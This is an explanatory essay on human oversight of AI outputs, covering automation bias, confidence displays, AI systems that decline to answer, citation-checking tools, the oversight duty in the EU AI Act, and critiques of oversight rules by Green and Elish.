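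Telling people when the AI is unsure has a weaker record. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure, but these participants did no better than people who saw only the explanation. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, matching expressions of doubt more closely to the AI's confidence also didn't improve people's own answers.

### Letting the system decline

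An AI system can keep users from following some wrong answers by declining to answer. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 decline whenever two attempts at a question disagreed, it withheld roughly four wrong answers for every right one. Withholding answers this way is worthwhile only for users who can find the answer elsewhere.

Letting an AI decline to answer also relies on the assumption that people will then judge the case as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption on clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). Hiding inaccurate predictions brought the clinicians' accuracy nearly back to its unaided level. But when they were told that the AI had declined, they missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without AI. Perhaps they took the message as a sign that nothing much was wrong.

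Overall accuracy may not reveal this harm. Suppose an AI declines to read 100 scans, 20 of which show cancer. Unaided doctors would miss four of the cancers and raise ten false alarms, making 14 mistakes. If the lack of an AI finding reassures them, they might miss seven cancers and raise seven false alarms. They would still make 14 mistakes, but three more patients would go without treatment. Displaying "not assessed, read as usual" may be safer than showing no finding, though a hospital would need to test that too.

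The lung pathology system made its errors on cases that were also hard for people, and the cases a system declines are likely to be hard for people too. Sending declined cases back to the same doctors without more time or another test may achieve little.

### Checks by ordinary software

Some questions have a definite answer that a simple program can look up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from Free Law Project, a US non-profit. One checks every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations and flags those it can't find. Lawyers can also connect the database to an AI assistant, so that the assistant looks up real cases before it answers.

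A flagged citation may still be real, because the database is incomplete. Suppose ten of 1,000 citations are invented and the database lacks 2% of the real ones. The program will flag the ten invented citations and about 20 real ones. A lawyer who deleted everything it flagged would lose about 20 good authorities, but looking up 30 citations by hand is far quicker than looking up 1,000. When lawyers look up flagged citations before deciding whether to delete them, the check removes nearly all overreliance on invented citations and adds very little underreliance.

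A program can also search for a quotation in its source, or compare a dose with the limit in a guideline. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, a program that compared each figure with the original table would have found the errors in digits. The workers could then have spent their time on the errors involving the reporting rules, since they missed most of those.

A program of this kind can't establish that a case is relevant or that an argument is sound, because both depend on what the text means. To check whether a later court has overturned a case, lawyers can use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision, but the established ones require a paid subscription. Hicks also cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, that found faults citation checks could miss. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to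 give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

For that reason, the label on a check matters. A busy partner may assume that somebody has read the cited cases if the label says "Verified" rather than "All cited cases exist", which is all the program checked.

### Why training didn't suffice

Flawed advice misled many physicians in Qazi's first trial despite their 20 hours of training. The plan for the second trial required at least ten hours of training, and the warnings still improved scores. Training may have helped, but it left errors that another safeguard could catch.

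One likely reason is that people can know a system makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, half of them with an automated aid. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one student followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18.

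These students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still relied on it when they shouldn't have. Lowering their trust further would have made their estimate less accurate. Taking the aid away wouldn't have helped either, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and students without it to about 84.

Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions while doctors were making decisions improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias beforehand. Training might work better if it covered the specific mistakes a given system makes. For example, lawyers could practise on briefs that misdescribe real cases, which would teach them more than another warning about invented cases.

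### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal duty of human oversight. The current text, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article requires a specific check only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border control.

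None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include marking students' work, scoring borrowers and assisting judges. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but they now have to take measures to support that understanding.

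Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. Skitka's students followed an aid even though they knew it was fallible. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness duty is also hard to enforce, and that the Act does too little about design and context as causes of the bias because it concentrates on providers. For example, the company that sells a diagnostic system can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how much time a doctor has to act on it.

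### Does oversight protect the public or the system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and compared the role they give human overseers with research on what people can do. Most of that research suggests that people can't reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for instance, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Green argues that requiring this kind of oversight gives officials an excuse to adopt bad systems.

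Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court was worried about the program's errors, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to show judges a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion doesn't remove its errors.

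Green would require a government agency to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then wait for public approval before using the algorithm. This proposal is more persuasive than his bleak view of human ability. His evidence mostly concerns older prediction tools, and Kim's experiment shows that even a list of sources can change how well people judge an answer. But the proposal makes sense even if he is too pessimistic, because it would allow any oversight that is shown to work.

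*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who takes the blame when oversight fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, summarises Elish's idea as follows: in a complex automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation survives. A doctor who must approve an AI draft every thirty seconds is in this position. Steven Howe, the lawyer whose AI-drafted brief misdescribed real cases, is not, or at least not to the same degree, because he spent six hours on the brief and could have opened the cases. The difference is whether the person had the time, information and authority to catch the error.

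The evidence is mixed for one defence of oversight rules, that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites earlier experiments in which accountability improved performance. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, made some pilots accountable during simulated flights, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance did make fewer errors, but that feeling may not have been the cause, since a careful pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments. Requiring a signature on a form is more like the accountability the researchers imposed than the kind those pilots felt.

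Accountability can also push people towards underreliance. If a doctor expects blame for following wrong AI advice but none for ignoring correct advice, it is safest for her to ignore the AI, even when that is worse for her patients.

It makes more sense to hold the hospital accountable for measurable results, since it chooses the system and sets the pace of work. The hospital could check its reviewers with two counts that Article 14 does not require. It could plant known errors in a sample of drafts, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove any remaining planted errors before the drafts reach a patient. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50, the true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The hospital would also need to count the sound drafts that reviewers wrongly changed, or it would reward them for rejecting everything.
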